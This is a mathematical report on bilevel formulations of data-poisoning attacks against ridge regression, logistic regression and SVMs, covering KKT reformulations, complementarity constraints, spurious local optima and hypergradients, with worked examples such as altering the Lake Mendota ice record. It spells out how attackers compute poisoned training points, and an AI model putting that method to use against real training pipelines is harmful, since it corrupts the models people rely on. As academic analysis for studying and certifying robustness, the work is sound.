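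Yes-or-no features make some of the products easier. In the model of Guedes-Ayala and colleagues, a category such as a house's neighbourhood is a row of variables that must each be 0 or 1. Multiplying a weight by such a variable gives either zero or the weight itself, and a few linear inequalities can express this exactly once the weight has known bounds. Trilinear terms with two binary features therefore become fully linear. Those with one binary and one continuous feature become bilinear, and those with two continuous features need an extra variable of the kind just described. (The penalty term in the published equations is half the derivative of the stated penalty, so taken literally they describe a learner that regularises half as strongly.)

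The substitution for linear regression is a few years older. The experiments in *Design of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression Using Bilevel Optimization* (2021) use a commercial solver on the single-level problem to generate all the poisoning points at once. A second version of the attack determines only some of the points in each round.

### Logistic regression

Logistic regression also has no constraints, but its gradient is not a polynomial. Let $\sigma(t) = 1/(1 + e^{-t})$ be the *sigmoid* function, which turns a score into a probability. For each training example, define

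$$a_i = \sigma(-y_i\, w^\top x_i),$$

the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label. It is about 0.12 for an example with margin 2 and about 0.88 for one with margin $-2$. With the penalty $\alpha\|w\|_2^2$ on all the weights, including the one that serves as the bias, the zero-gradient condition is

$$2\alpha w = \sum_{i=1}^n y_i\, a_i\, x_i + \sum_{k=1}^q y^p_k\, a^p_k\, x^p_k .$$

The trained weights are a weighted sum of the examples, and the examples that the model gets most wrong count most.

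For the two points of the earlier example, with the answer 1 now read as the class label $+1$, this becomes

$$2\alpha w = \sigma(-w) + z\,\sigma(-zw) .$$

The product $zw$ now appears inside an exponential, and another $z$ multiplies the result. No elementary formula for $w$ can be substituted into the attacker's objective, so the weight has to remain an unknown. The clean data also complicate the problem more than in ridge regression, because each clean example adds its own sigmoid term.

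Costa and colleagues show that these equations can be rearranged until bilinear terms are the only source of non-convexity. Their first move is to treat the $a_i$ as variables between 0 and 1 and to replace each vector of poisoned features by $h_k = a^p_k x^p_k$. The stationarity condition then has the linear form

$$2\alpha w = \sum_{i=1}^n y_i\, a_i\, x_i + \sum_{k=1}^q y^p_k\, h_k .$$

The requirement that every poisoned feature lie between 0 and 1 becomes $0 \le h_{kj} \le a^p_k$, which is also linear. The attacker then recovers the features by dividing $h_k$ by $a^p_k$, which is never zero for a trained model.

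So far nothing ties the $a_i$ to the sigmoid. One could write $n + q$ sigmoid equations, but Costa and colleagues need only one convex inequality. Let $\theta_i = -y_i w^\top x_i$, so that the loss on example $i$ is $\log(1 + e^{\theta_i})$. For any $\theta$ and any $a$ between 0 and 1,

$$\log(1 + e^{\theta}) + a \log a + (1-a)\log(1-a) - a\theta \;\ge\; 0,$$

and the left side is zero only when $a = \sigma(\theta)$. At $\theta = 0$, for instance, it is zero for $a = 0.5$ and about 0.37 for $a = 0.9$. If the sum of these gaps over all the examples is zero, then every single gap is zero and every $a_i$ has the correct value.

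The sum contains the products $a_i\theta_i$, which would not be convex. But multiplying the stationarity condition by $w$ shows that those products add up to $-2\alpha\|w\|_2^2$. Replacing them gives the constraint

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n+q} \Big[\log(1+e^{\theta_i}) + a_i\log a_i + (1-a_i)\log(1-a_i)\Big] + 2\alpha\|w\|_2^2 \;\le\; 0,$$

where the sum now runs over clean and poisoned examples alike. Every term on the left is convex. Since the gaps can't be negative, the only way to satisfy the inequality is with a total of exactly zero.

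The same identity makes the attacker's objective easier to maximise. The clean loss is convex in the weights, and maximising a convex function is hard in general. But the identity's left side is zero at every feasible point, so the clean loss equals the negative of the sum of the other terms on that side, which is concave. The definition of $\theta$ for the poisoning points is still difficult to handle. In the new variables it is $a^p_k \theta^p_k = -y^p_k\, w^\top h_k$, one equation per poisoning point, with products of two variables on both sides. Products of features and weights now appear only in these $q$ equations.

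### The support vector machine

The SVM does have constraints, so its multipliers matter. Let $i$ run over all $n + q$ training examples. Give the margin constraint $y_i(w^\top x_i + b) \ge 1 - \xi_i$ the multiplier $\lambda_i$ and the constraint $\xi_i \ge 0$ the multiplier $\nu_i$. Stationarity has to hold for the weights, the bias and the slacks, which gives

$$w = \sum_i \lambda_i y_i x_i, \qquad \sum_i \lambda_i y_i = 0, \qquad \lambda_i + \nu_i = C .$$

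Feasibility consists of the two original constraints together with $\lambda_i \ge 0$ and $\nu_i \ge 0$. Complementarity requires

$$\lambda_i\,\big(y_i(w^\top x_i + b) - 1 + \xi_i\big) = 0, \qquad \nu_i\, \xi_i = 0 .$$

The last stationarity equation allows us to write $C - \lambda_i$ for $\nu_i$ and drop that multiplier. If $F(w, b)$ is the attacker's gain from the trained model, the single-level problem is

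$$\max_{x^p,\, w,\, b,\, \xi,\, \lambda}\; F(w,b) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x^p_k \in [0,1]^d,\quad w = \sum_i \lambda_i y_i x_i,\quad \sum_i \lambda_i y_i = 0,$$

$$0 \le \lambda_i \;\perp\; y_i(w^\top x_i + b) - 1 + \xi_i \ge 0, \qquad 0 \le \xi_i \;\perp\; C - \lambda_i \ge 0 .$$

The symbol $\perp$ means that the product of the two quantities is zero. A problem with constraints of this type is a *mathematical program with complementarity constraints*, or MPCC.

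Together the complementarity conditions sort the training examples into three cases by margin. An example with a margin above 1 has no slack and a multiplier of zero, so it does not contribute to the sum that gives $w$. An example with a margin below 1 has positive slack, and its multiplier must equal $C$. At a margin of exactly 1, the multiplier may lie anywhere from 0 to $C$. The examples with positive multipliers are the *support vectors*. Li, Li and Zemkoho (2021), in *Bilevel hyperparameter optimization for support vector classification*, divide the cases further, for instance by whether an example with positive slack is on the wrong side of the boundary.

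The two-point example shows how the cases change as the attacker moves a point. The learner is now an SVM without a bias and with $C = 1$, and the answer 1 is again a class label. For $z$ between $-1$ and 0, both multipliers equal 1 and the trained weight is $w = 1 + z$. For $z$ between 0 and 1, the clean point has a margin of exactly 1, its multiplier is $1 - z$, and the weight stays at 1. The poisoning point is still a support vector, but moving it doesn't change the weight because the clean point's multiplier changes to compensate. The response therefore has a kink at $z = 0$, while the least-squares response to the same two points is smooth everywhere.

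Every example can be in any of these three cases, so 100 examples allow up to $3^{100}$ combinations, or about $5 \times 10^{47}$. Most of them are inconsistent with the other constraints, but a solver still has to rule them out. *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* describes the complementarity conditions as combinatorial for this reason, and many exact methods encode each either-or condition with a binary variable. Complementarity also makes a problem non-convex, even if everything else in it is linear. The pairs of non-negative numbers whose product is zero form two half-lines that meet at the origin, and this set contains $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ but not their midpoint.

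In a poisoning attack, constraints other than the complementarity conditions are also nonlinear. When the leader chooses poisoned features, the equation for $w$ contains the products $\lambda_k x^p_k$, and the margin constraint contains $w^\top x^p_k$. The complementarity condition multiplies that margin by $\lambda_k$, which makes it trilinear. Li and colleagues use an SVM as the follower, but their leader chooses the constant $C$ and does not change the data, so all their constraints are linear apart from the complementarity conditions.

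Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Disciplined Bilevel Programming*, identify the same two sources of non-convexity, complementarity and products across the two levels, for a large class of convex followers. Their software automates the substitution, which is tedious and easy to get wrong by hand. It first rewrites the follower's problem in a standard form with extra variables. In that form, the leader's variables enter the follower's data only linearly, so the KKT conditions contain no product of more than two variables. Trilinear terms can therefore be avoided by reformulating the problem, but bilinear terms are much harder to remove.

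The substitution also selects the optimistic version of the problem over the pessimistic one. In the two-example SVM with $C = 1/4$, both multipliers equal $1/4$ and the conditions hold for every optimal bias. The bias is a decision variable in the single-level problem, so a solver that maximises the attacker's gain will choose the optimal bias that helps the attacker most.

Mei and Zhu tested this kind of SVM attack on 1,600 wines with 11 measured properties and a label for good or poor quality. Their attacker wanted the SVM to treat alcohol as practically the only property that mattered. A simple attack that moved each wine just far enough to suit the target weights needed an effort of 515. The optimised attack needed 370 and mainly changed the alcohol values.

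### Changing labels or responses instead of features

The products depend on what the attacker can change. Mei and Zhu restricted their method to quantities that vary continuously and left attacks on class labels to future work. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, consider an attacker who may flip a limited share of the labels. They start from the *dual* of the SVM problem, an equivalent form in which the multipliers $\lambda_i$ are the unknowns. For an SVM without a bias, its stationarity condition is

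$$\sum_j \tilde y_i\, \tilde y_j\, \lambda_j\, Q_{ij} - 1 - u_i + v_i = 0 .$$

The $\tilde y_i$ are the labels after the attack, and $Q_{ij}$ measures the similarity of inputs $i$ and $j$, which for a linear SVM is $x_i^\top x_j$. The new multipliers $u_i$ and $v_i$ belong to the constraints $\lambda_i \ge 0$ and $\lambda_i \le C$. The value of $u_i$ is the amount by which the margin exceeds 1, and $v_i$ is the hinge loss. The attacker does not change the features, so every $Q_{ij}$ is a known number, but the products of two labels and a multiplier are still trilinear. These terms are easier to handle than those in ridge regression because a label has only two possible values.

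In regression, the attacker may be able to change only the answers, or *responses*. The awkward products then vanish. Ordinary least squares satisfies $X^\top X w = X^\top y$, and $X$ is now a matrix of known numbers. If the attacker adds a vector of changes $\delta$ to the clean responses, the fitted weights are

$$\hat w = \hat w_0 + A\delta, \qquad A = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top,$$

where $\hat w_0$ are the weights without an attack. The response of the learner is linear in $\delta$. The same holds for ridge regression with $X^\top X + \alpha I$ in place of $X^\top X$.

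Mei and Zhu's two attacks on the Lake Mendota ice record follow from this formula. The attacker has to raise the slope from about $-0.1$ days a year to at least zero. Adding one day to the figure for year $t$ changes the slope by

$$a_t = \frac{t - 1950}{85{,}850},$$

where the denominator is the sum of $(t - 1950)^2$ over all 101 years. With squared changes as the effort, the attack is

$$\min_\delta\; \sum_t \delta_t^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad -0.1 + \sum_t a_t \delta_t \ge 0 .$$

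The attacker's problem is convex with one linear constraint, so we can solve it using its own KKT conditions. Stationarity requires $2\delta_t = \lambda a_t$, so the change in each year is proportional to that year's influence on the slope. The constraint must be tight, which fixes the scale and gives $\delta_t = 0.1\,(t - 1950)$. The changes run from $-5$ days in 1900 to $+5$ days in 2000, and only 1950, the pivot, keeps its original value.

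If effort is the sum of the absolute changes, the attacker should change only the first and last years, where $a_t$ is largest in absolute value. Changing either year's value by one day changes the slope by $50/85{,}850$, so cancelling a slope of $-0.1$ takes about 172 days. Mei and Zhu's attacker adds these days to the final year, but subtracting them from the first year, 1900, would work equally well, as would any split between the two.

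Each attack is worse by the other's standard. The tilt changes the record by a total of 255 days, compared with 172 for the one-year attack, but its sum of squared changes is about 860, compared with 29,500 for the one-year attack.

The one-year attack is also physically implausible. According to the Wisconsin State Climatology Office's *History of Ice Freezing and Thawing on Lake Mendota*, the ice has lasted between 21 and 161 days in every winter since 1852. Adding 172 days to even the shortest of these winters would give 193, a month more than the longest. A more careful attacker could limit the change in any one year to 30 days. The problem remains easy to solve because the objective and constraints can all be written in linear form. The best attack then alters six years, three at each end of the record, and the total change rises only from 172 to about 175 days.

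Mei and Zhu's attacker minimises a convex effort, but an attacker who wants to maximise the model's squared error has a harder problem, because the error is a convex function of $\delta$ and can have several local maxima. In *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026), such an attacker alters the responses of 100 training points, with a budget of 3% of the size of the response vector. Averaged over five instances, the error on clean validation data more than doubled from 8.48, and the attack remained effective on test data that the attacker had not used.

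## When does a solution of the single-level problem solve the original one?

The single-level problem adds the learner's multipliers to the bilevel problem's unknowns. The attacker does not need their values, but they can change what a solver returns. If the training problem is convex and the solver finds a global optimum, the solution is nearly always a best attack in the original problem too. If the solver finds only a local optimum, moving a poisoning point slightly may still improve the attack.

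### Global optima

Dempe and Dutta proved a theorem for the convex case in 2012, which Dempe and Zemkoho restate in *KKT Reformulation and Necessary Conditions for Optimality in Nonsmooth Bilevel Optimization*. It assumes that, for every dataset $D$ the attacker may choose, the training problem is convex in the weights $w$ and satisfies Slater's condition, meaning that some model, however poor, satisfies all the inequalities strictly. Under these assumptions, a pair $(D, w)$ is a global optimum of the bilevel problem if and only if, with suitable multipliers, it is a global optimum of the single-level problem.

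Under these assumptions, $w$ is optimal for $D$ exactly when some multipliers satisfy the KKT conditions together with $D$ and $w$. The two problems therefore allow the same pairs $(D, w)$. The attacker's objective doesn't contain the multipliers, so the same pairs are best in both problems.

Salas (2024), in *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*, gives two examples of what can happen without Slater's condition. In one, the leader chooses $s$ to minimise $(s-1)^2 + t^2$, and the follower chooses $t$ to minimise $s^2 t$ subject to $t^2 \le 0$. The follower's only feasible choice is $t = 0$, so the leader's best choice is $s = 1$, with an objective value of 0. But the follower's stationarity condition is $s^2 + 2\lambda t = 0$, which forces $s = 0$ when $t = 0$. The solution of the single-level problem is therefore $s = t = 0$, with an objective value of 1, and it does not solve the original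 problem.

In the other example, Slater's condition fails for only one of the leader's decisions. The leader minimises $s \ge 0$, and the follower minimises $t_1$ subject to $t_1^2 - t_2 \le s$ and $t_1^2 + t_2 \le 0$. The leader's best decision is $s = 0$, which is where Slater's condition fails. The follower's two multipliers both equal 2.5 at $s = 0.02$ and 25 at $s = 0.0002$, but no multipliers exist at $s = 0$. The single-level problem therefore has no solution, although a solver could get as close to $s = 0$ as its number format allows.

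Neither failure can occur with the learners in this report. Ridge regression and logistic regression have no constraints. For the SVM, setting $w = 0$, $b = 0$ and every slack to 2 satisfies all the constraints strictly, whatever the data.

### Local optima

Dempe and Dutta also found that local optima may not correspond, even when both assumptions hold. In their counterexample, which Dempe reproduces, the follower solves

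$$\min_t\; -t \quad \text{subject to} \quad s + t \le 1, \quad -s + t \le 1,$$

and the leader minimises $(s-1)^2 + (t-1)^2$. The follower's best response is $t = 1 - |s|$. The leader's best decision is $s = 0.5$, which gives $t = 0.5$ and a cost of 0.5, and there are no other local optima.

At $s = 0$ the response is $t = 1$ and the leader's cost is 1. Increasing $s$ slightly lowers the cost, since $s = 0.1$ gives $t = 0.9$ and a cost of 0.82. In the single-level problem, a point also includes the multipliers, and stationarity requires $\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 = 1$. The multipliers are $(1, 0)$ when $s > 0$, where only the first constraint is tight, and $(0, 1)$ when $s < 0$. At $s = 0$ both constraints are tight, so any nonnegative multipliers that sum to 1 are allowed.

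Suppose a solver arrives at $s = 0$, $t = 1$ with multipliers $(0, 1)$. At every nearby feasible point $\lambda_2$ is still positive, so by complementarity the second constraint is tight and $t = 1 + s$. The first constraint then requires $s \le 0$, where the cost is $(s-1)^2 + s^2 \ge 1$, so the point is a local optimum of the single-level problem. To increase $s$, the solver would first have to change the multipliers from $(0, 1)$ to $(1, 0)$, which does not lower the cost and takes it well outside the neighbourhood.

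Under the same assumptions, $(D, w)$ is a local optimum of the bilevel problem exactly when it is a local optimum of the single-level problem with *every* valid choice of multipliers. The reformulation therefore keeps all the local optima of the bilevel problem but can add false ones, and a solver that returns only one set of multipliers doesn't show which kind it has found. Ye (2019), in *Constraint qualifications and optimality conditions in bilevel optimization*, calls this "very bad news", because a local optimum is usually the best one can find in a non-convex problem. If the multipliers are unique, every local optimum of the single-level problem is also a local optimum of the bilevel problem.

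### Ridge regression and logistic regression

The KKT conditions for these two learners have no multipliers. With a penalty on all the weights, the gradient of the training objective is zero only at the trained model, so the constraints "the gradient is zero" and "$w$ minimises the training objective" allow the same pairs $(D, w)$. The single-level problem therefore has the same feasible set and objective as the original, and so the same local and global optima.

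A local optimum stays a local optimum with the extra variables from the previous section, because points that are close together in one set of variables are close together in the other. In ridge regression, the prediction $u_k = w^\top x^p_k$ is a continuous function of the data and the weights. The variables $a_i$ and $h_k$ that Costa and colleagues use for logistic regression are also continuous functions of the data and the weights, and the map from $h_k$ back to the features is continuous.

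The attacker's own problem isn't convex, so a solver can still get stuck at a poor local optimum. That optimum is a feature of the attack itself, not a by-product of the KKT conditions.

### The support vector machine

For the SVM, the answer depends on the examples with a margin of exactly 1, because all the others have multipliers fixed at 0 or $C$. Suppose two different sets of multipliers fit the same trained model, and let $\delta_i$ be the difference for example $i$. Since both sets satisfy the stationarity conditions,

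$$\sum_i \delta_i\, y_i\, x_i = 0, \qquad \sum_i \delta_i\, y_i = 0,$$

where the sums run over the examples with a margin of exactly 1. If the vectors $(x_i, 1)$ of these examples are linearly independent, every $\delta_i$ must be zero and the multipliers are unique. If the vectors are dependent and the multipliers involved lie strictly between 0 and $C$, there are infinitely many valid sets.

With $d$ features, $d + 2$ examples on the margin are always dependent. A course handout, *SVM example*, has four points in the plane, with $(-1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ in one class and $(1, -1)$ and $(1, 1)$ in the other. The best boundary is the vertical axis, and all four margins are 1. If $C$ is at least $1/2$, the multipliers can be $1/4$ for every point, or $1/2$ for each of the two upper points and zero for the lower ones. Both choices give the same trained model.

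Burges and Crisp (1999) note in *Uniqueness of the SVM Solution* that the optimal model can be unique when the multipliers are not, and vice versa. The four points have one optimal model and many sets of multipliers. The earlier two-example SVM with $C = 1/4$ has many optimal biases but only one set of multipliers, $1/4$ for each example.

A false local optimum can appear in a very small poisoning attack. Suppose the SVM without a bias from the previous section is trained with $C = 0.6$ on a clean example at 1 and a poisoning point at $z$, both labelled $+1$. The attacker chooses $z$ between 0 and 2 to maximise the hinge loss on the clean example. For $z$ between $2/3$ and 1, the trained weight is 1 and the clean loss is zero. For $z$ between 1 and $5/3$, the weight is $1/z$, because a point further out reaches a margin of 1 with a smaller weight and the penalty is lower for smaller weights.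 At $z = 1.1$, the weight is about 0.91 and the clean loss is about 0.09. The largest possible clean loss is 0.4, which occurs at $z = 0$ and at any $z$ from $5/3$ to 2.

At $z = 1$ both examples have a margin of exactly 1. Their multipliers must sum to 1, and each can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. What a solver can do next depends on the split:

| Multipliers at $z = 1$ (clean, poisoning) | Nearby feasible values of $z$ | Local optimum of the single-level problem? |
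|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4 | 1 and above | No, since a larger $z$ raises the clean loss |
| 0.5, 0.5 | only 1 | Yes, for any attacker's objective |
| 0.4, 0.6 | 1 and below | Yes, since the clean loss stays at zero |

In the bilevel problem, $z = 1$ is not a local optimum for the attacker, because the clean loss is zero there and increasing $z$ slightly raises it.

The poisoning point at $z = 1$ is a copy of the clean example, so an attacker who starts a search from copies of clean data with their labels unchanged may start in this trap. A copy with the opposite label avoids it, because its margin is the negative of the original's and the two margins can't both be 1.

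An attacker can run into such coincidences even if they are rare in random data. According to a theorem Dempe cites, random perturbations of a fixed optimisation problem almost never leave the gradients of its tight constraints dependent. But the attacker changes the training problem by moving the poisoning point, and moving it continuously from 0.5 to 1.5 takes it through $z = 1$.

#### The dual form

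In the dual form that Sabanayagam and colleagues use for an SVM without a bias, the learner chooses the $\lambda_i$. For a given dataset and $\lambda$, stationarity fixes the difference $u_i - v_i$ between the multipliers of the two bounds on $\lambda_i$. Since $\lambda_i$ can't equal both 0 and $C$, complementarity makes at least one of $u_i$ and $v_i$ zero, so the difference determines both. The multipliers are therefore always unique, and the local optima of the single-level problem are exactly those of the bilevel problem with the dual as its lower level.

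For an attacker who can move features, this is less of an improvement than it sounds. The dual may have several solutions $\lambda$, and at $z = 1$ in the example it has the whole range of splits in the table. The split $(0.4, 0.6)$ is now part of the learner's decision instead of a by-product, so the false local optimum has become a true local optimum of a slightly different bilevel problem. The gap has moved to the step from the weights to the dual. It closes if the matrix $Q$ of similarities between the inputs is positive definite, because the dual then has a single solution. (With a bias, the dual has an additional equality constraint whose multiplier is the bias, and that multiplier may not be unique.)

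Sabanayagam and colleagues' method isn't affected. Their attacker flips labels, which can't change in small steps, and a certificate needs the global optimum anyway. All the optimal $\lambda$ also give the same weights and hence the same predictions.

### Why complementarity troubles ordinary solvers

Many solvers have convergence proofs that usually assume the *Mangasarian-Fromovitz constraint qualification* (MFCQ). At a feasible point, MFCQ requires the gradients of the equality constraints to be linearly independent. It also requires a direction that keeps the equalities satisfied to first order and leads strictly inside every tight inequality.

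No feasible point of an MPCC satisfies this condition. Each complementary pair has the constraints $a \ge 0$, $b \ge 0$ and $ab = 0$. If $a = 0$ and $b > 0$, a direction strictly inside $a \ge 0$ has to increase $a$, but that changes $ab$ at the rate $b$, which breaks the equality. If $a$ and $b$ are both zero, the gradient of $ab$ is zero, so it can't belong to a linearly independent set. Replacing $ab = 0$ with $ab \le 0$ doesn't help, because the feasible set is still two half-lines, with no interior.

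One consequence is that a solver's estimates of the multipliers for the attacker's problem, which are different from the learner's multipliers, can grow without limit. Suppose the attacker minimises $a + (b-1)^2$, so that the optimum is $a = 0$, $b = 1$. If $\rho$ is the multiplier of $ab = 0$, then by stationarity the multiplier of $a \ge 0$ is $1 + \rho$. The pairs $(1 + \rho, \rho)$ that are valid therefore include $(1, 0)$, $(101, 100)$ and $(1{,}000{,}001,\, 1{,}000{,}000)$.

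A solver may also wrongly conclude that no solution exists. Many solvers replace the constraints by linear approximations at the current point. At $a = 0.1$, $b = 0.9$, the approximation of $ab = 0$ is $0.9a + 0.1b = 0.09$. If the problem also requires $b \ge 1$, this equation forces $a$ to be negative, which violates $a \ge 0$. The approximate problem then has no feasible point, although the nearby point $a = 0$, $b = 1$ satisfies the real constraints.

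Ye (2010), in *Necessary optimality conditions for multiobjective bilevel programs*, warns that classical algorithms may fail for this reason, and that the ordinary KKT conditions may not hold even at an optimum. Experience has been kinder than theory. Hatz, Leyffer and colleagues (2013), in *Regularizing Bilevel Nonlinear Programs by Lifting*, describe the record of sequential quadratic programming on MPCCs as quite promising and note that most specialised methods need far more computation. (Sequential quadratic programming solves a series of problems with a quadratic objective and linearised constraints.)

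Ridge regression and logistic regression avoid this problem in their plain gradient form. The derivative of the stationarity equations with respect to the weights is the matrix of second derivatives of the training objective, which is invertible because the objective is strongly convex. The gradients of all the tight constraints, including the limits on the poisoned features, are therefore linearly independent, which is a stronger condition than MFCQ. The convex inequality of Costa and colleagues lacks this advantage. Its left side is never negative when the other constraints hold, so no direction leads to a feasible point where the inequality is strict. This matters for gradient-based solvers, but much less for global solvers that divide up the feasible set.

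### What the weaker stationarity conditions guarantee

Researchers have devised alternatives to the KKT conditions for MPCCs. These drop the constraint $ab = 0$ and assign separate multipliers $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_b$ to $a \ge 0$ and $b \ge 0$. They differ from one another only at a *corner*, where $a = b = 0$. For the SVM, a corner occurs when a training example has a margin of exactly 1 and a multiplier of exactly 0 or $C$. The trained weight typically has a kink there, as at $z = 2/3$ in the example above.

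In a minimisation, the conditions at a corner are these:

- *C-stationarity*, after Clarke: $\sigma_a \sigma_b \ge 0$.
- *M-stationarity*, after Mordukhovich: both multipliers are positive, or at least one is zero.
- *S-stationarity*, for "strong": neither multiplier is negative.

Every S-stationary point is M-stationary, and every M-stationary point is C-stationary. If a pair $a, b$ has no other constraints, $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_b$ are simply the slopes of the objective in the two directions, which makes the differences easy to see at the point $(0, 0)$:

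| Objective to minimise | $\sigma_a,\, \sigma_b$ | Strongest condition satisfied | Is there a better point nearby? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(a+1)^2 + (b+1)^2$ | 2, 2 | S | No |
| $(a-1)^2 + b^2$ | −2, 0 | M | Yes, by increasing $a$ |
| $(a-1)^2 + (b-1)^2$ | −2, −2 | C | Yes, by increasing either |

The M-stationary case comes from *Piecewise M-Stationarity and Convergence of a Bounding Algorithm for Mathematical Programs* (2026). In the C-stationary case, $(0, 0)$ is the worst point in its neighbourhood. According to *Local Convergence Results for Sequential Quadratic Programming with Complementarity Constraints* (2026), only S-stationarity rules out a feasible direction in which the objective falls to first order. If no pair is at a corner, all three conditions coincide.

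S-stationarity is the strongest condition and the most useful one to verify, but a local optimum may not satisfy it. Every local optimum is S-stationary if *MPCC-LICQ* holds, meaning that the gradients of all the tight constraints, leaving out the products, are linearly independent. Hatz and colleagues show that MPCC-LICQ can fail even when the follower's problem is strongly convex and has unique multipliers. In their example, the leader minimises $-s + 2t_1 + t_2$, and the follower minimises $(s - t_1)^2 + t_2^2$ over non-negative $t_1$ and $t_2$. At the solution, where every variable is zero, the single-level problem has five variables and six tight constraints, so the six gradients can't be linearly independent.

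Under weaker assumptions, a local optimum may be only M-stationary, so M-stationarity is a safer test for discarding candidates. Many algorithms find C-stationary points. Dempe (2017) analyses a method that enforces the learner's KKT conditions only within a tolerance, then shrinks the tolerance to zero. The stationary points it finds converge to C-stationary points under an MPCC version of MFCQ. If the solver finds a local optimum at each tolerance, these optima converge to local optima of the bilevel problem under weak assumptions. In the SVM example, the tolerance helps because $z$ can rise slightly above 1 before the learner's multipliers have fully adjusted.

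Stationarity alone doesn't prove that a point is a local optimum. The usual proof uses a *second-order sufficient condition*, which checks the problem's curvature to show that the point is strictly better than all its neighbours. This condition can never hold when the learner's problem has several sets of multipliers at that point. *Sufficient optimality conditions in bilevel programming* (2019) points out that moving from one set to another leaves the objective unchanged, so the point always has neighbours that are just as good.

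The pessimistic version of the bilevel problem has this difficulty in a more general form. *A true single-level reformulation for pessimistic bilevel optimization* (2026) reformulates it as an ordinary optimisation problem and proves that the second-order condition fails at every KKT point of that problem. A poisoner does not need this harder reformulation if the learner has a single optimal model.

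### Non-convex training problems

If the training problem is not convex, its KKT conditions hold at every local minimum, and also at saddle points and maxima. The single-level problem therefore lets the attacker choose models that training would not return.

The economist James Mirrlees gave the standard example. The leader minimises $(s-2)^2 + (t-1)^2$, and the follower chooses $t$ to minimise

$$-s\,e^{-(t+1)^2} - e^{-(t-1)^2} .$$

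For positive $s$ near 1, this function has two local minima in $t$, one near $-1$ and one near $1$, with a local maximum between them. The minimum near $1$ is lower when $s < 1$, and the one near $-1$ is lower when $s > 1$. The leader would prefer the point $(2, 1)$, but at $s = 2$ the follower would choose the minimum near $t = -1$. The leader's best choice is $s = 1$, where the two minima are equally low, provided the follower picks the one at $t \approx 0.957$. The leader's objective value is then about 1.00.

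Setting the follower's derivative to zero gives the curve

$$s = \frac{1-t}{1+t}\, e^{4t},$$

and the single-level problem minimises the leader's cost along it. The minimum is at about $s = 1.99$, $t = 0.895$, with an apparent cost of 0.011. But $t = 0.895$ is the bottom of the shallower valley. The follower's true response to $s = 1.99$ is $t \approx -0.98$, which costs the leader about 3.9, nearly four times as much as the best decision.

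*Directional first order approach for a class of bilevel programs* (2026) notes that the true optimum, $(1, 0.957)$, isn't a stationary point of the single-level problem, because the leader's cost keeps falling along the curve past $s = 1$. Listing all the stationary points and checking each one against the follower's problem would therefore miss the optimum.

In *New Necessary Optimality Conditions for Bilevel Programs*, Ye and Zhu (2010) conclude that the KKT approach is in general not valid for non-convex followers. In their simpler example, the leader minimises $(s - 0.5)^2 + (t-2)^2$ with $s$ between 0 and 4, and the follower minimises $t^3 - 3t$ subject to $t \ge s - 3$. The leader's best decision is $s = 1$, with the response $t = 1$ and an objective value of 1.25. Solving the single-level problem instead gives $s = 0.5$ and $t = 1$, with an apparent objective value of 1. But the follower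 would respond to $s = 0.5$ with $t = -2.5$, and the leader's objective value would be 20.25.

How serious this is for poisoning depends on where training stops. A descent algorithm that starts near $t = 1$ might well stop at the shallower of the two minima in Mirrlees's example, so a model that is only locally optimal isn't necessarily unrealistic. But the curve also contains $s = 1$, $t = 0$, which is the local maximum between the two minima, and a minimisation method would not normally stop there.

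Saddle points can be worse, because they may satisfy the KKT conditions for every dataset. Suppose a model's slope is the product of two weights, $w_1 w_2$, as in the simplest neural network, and training minimises the squared error without a penalty. At $w_1 = w_2 = 0$, both derivatives of the error are zero for any dataset. A slope of zero is therefore feasible in the single-level problem even if the attacker adds no poisoning points, although it usually doesn't minimise the training error.

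One way to exclude such models is to require $O_L(D, w) \le V(D)$, where $V(D)$ is the lowest value the learner's objective can attain on the dataset $D$. *Theoretical and numerical comparison of the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker and value function reformulations* (2020) explains that this *value-function reformulation* preserves both local and global optima, even without convexity. However, $V$ may have kinks and rarely has a formula, so evaluating the constraint means solving the training problem to global optimality. MFCQ fails again because the inequality can hold only with equality. Ye and Zhu combine the value function with the KKT conditions, which are then redundant as constraints but make the true optimum more likely to be a stationary point.

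## Why do attack algorithms stop at local optima?

For ridge regression and logistic regression, the single-level problem has the same local and global optima as the bilevel one, but it is still hard to solve because it isn't convex. Most published attacks use methods that change the poisoned data in small steps and stop when no small change makes the attack stronger.

### Two peaks in the two-point example

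In the earlier least-squares example, the clean data were the point $(1,1)$ and the attacker added $(z, 1)$ with $z$ between $-1$ and 1. Training gives the slope $w = (1+z)/(1+z^2)$, so the clean loss is

$$(w-1)^2 = \left(\frac{z(1-z)}{1+z^2}\right)^2 .$$

| $z$ | Slope $w$ | Clean loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1.154 | 0.024 |
| 0.414 | 1.207 | 0.043 |
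| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The clean loss has two local maxima because the attacker can do harm by making the line either too steep or too flat. At $z = \sqrt2 - 1 \approx 0.414$ the line is as steep as the attacker can make it, and the clean loss is about 0.043. At $z = -1$ the line is flat and the clean loss is 1, the global maximum. An attacker who starts at $z = 0.2$ and only accepts improvements will move to 0.414 and stop there, having done about 4% of the possible damage. To reach $-1$, the attacker would have to pass through $z = 0$, where the poisoning point has no effect on the slope.

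The same thing can happen in larger problems. The clean loss of a linear model grows as the weights move away from their clean values in either direction, and each direction can have its own best attack. With more weights, there are more directions.

### The hypergradient

To improve an attack in small steps, the attacker needs to know how a small change in the data $D$ changes the trained model. Let $F(D, w)$ be the attacker's gain from data $D$ and model $w$, and let $\hat w(D)$ be the model that training produces from $D$. The attacker maximises $J(D) = F(D, \hat w(D))$, whose gradient is called the *hypergradient*.

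There is usually no formula for $\hat w(D)$ to differentiate, but there is an equation that it satisfies. For a learner without constraints, $\nabla_w O_L(D, \hat w(D)) = 0$ for every dataset $D$. Since the left side stays at zero when $D$ changes, its derivative with respect to $D$ is zero too:

$$\nabla^2_{wD} O_L + \nabla^2_{ww} O_L\, \frac{d\hat w}{dD} = 0 .$$

Solving for $d\hat w/dD$ and applying the chain rule gives

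$$\nabla J(D) = \nabla_D F - \nabla^2_{Dw} O_L \left(\nabla^2_{ww} O_L\right)^{-1} \nabla_w F .$$

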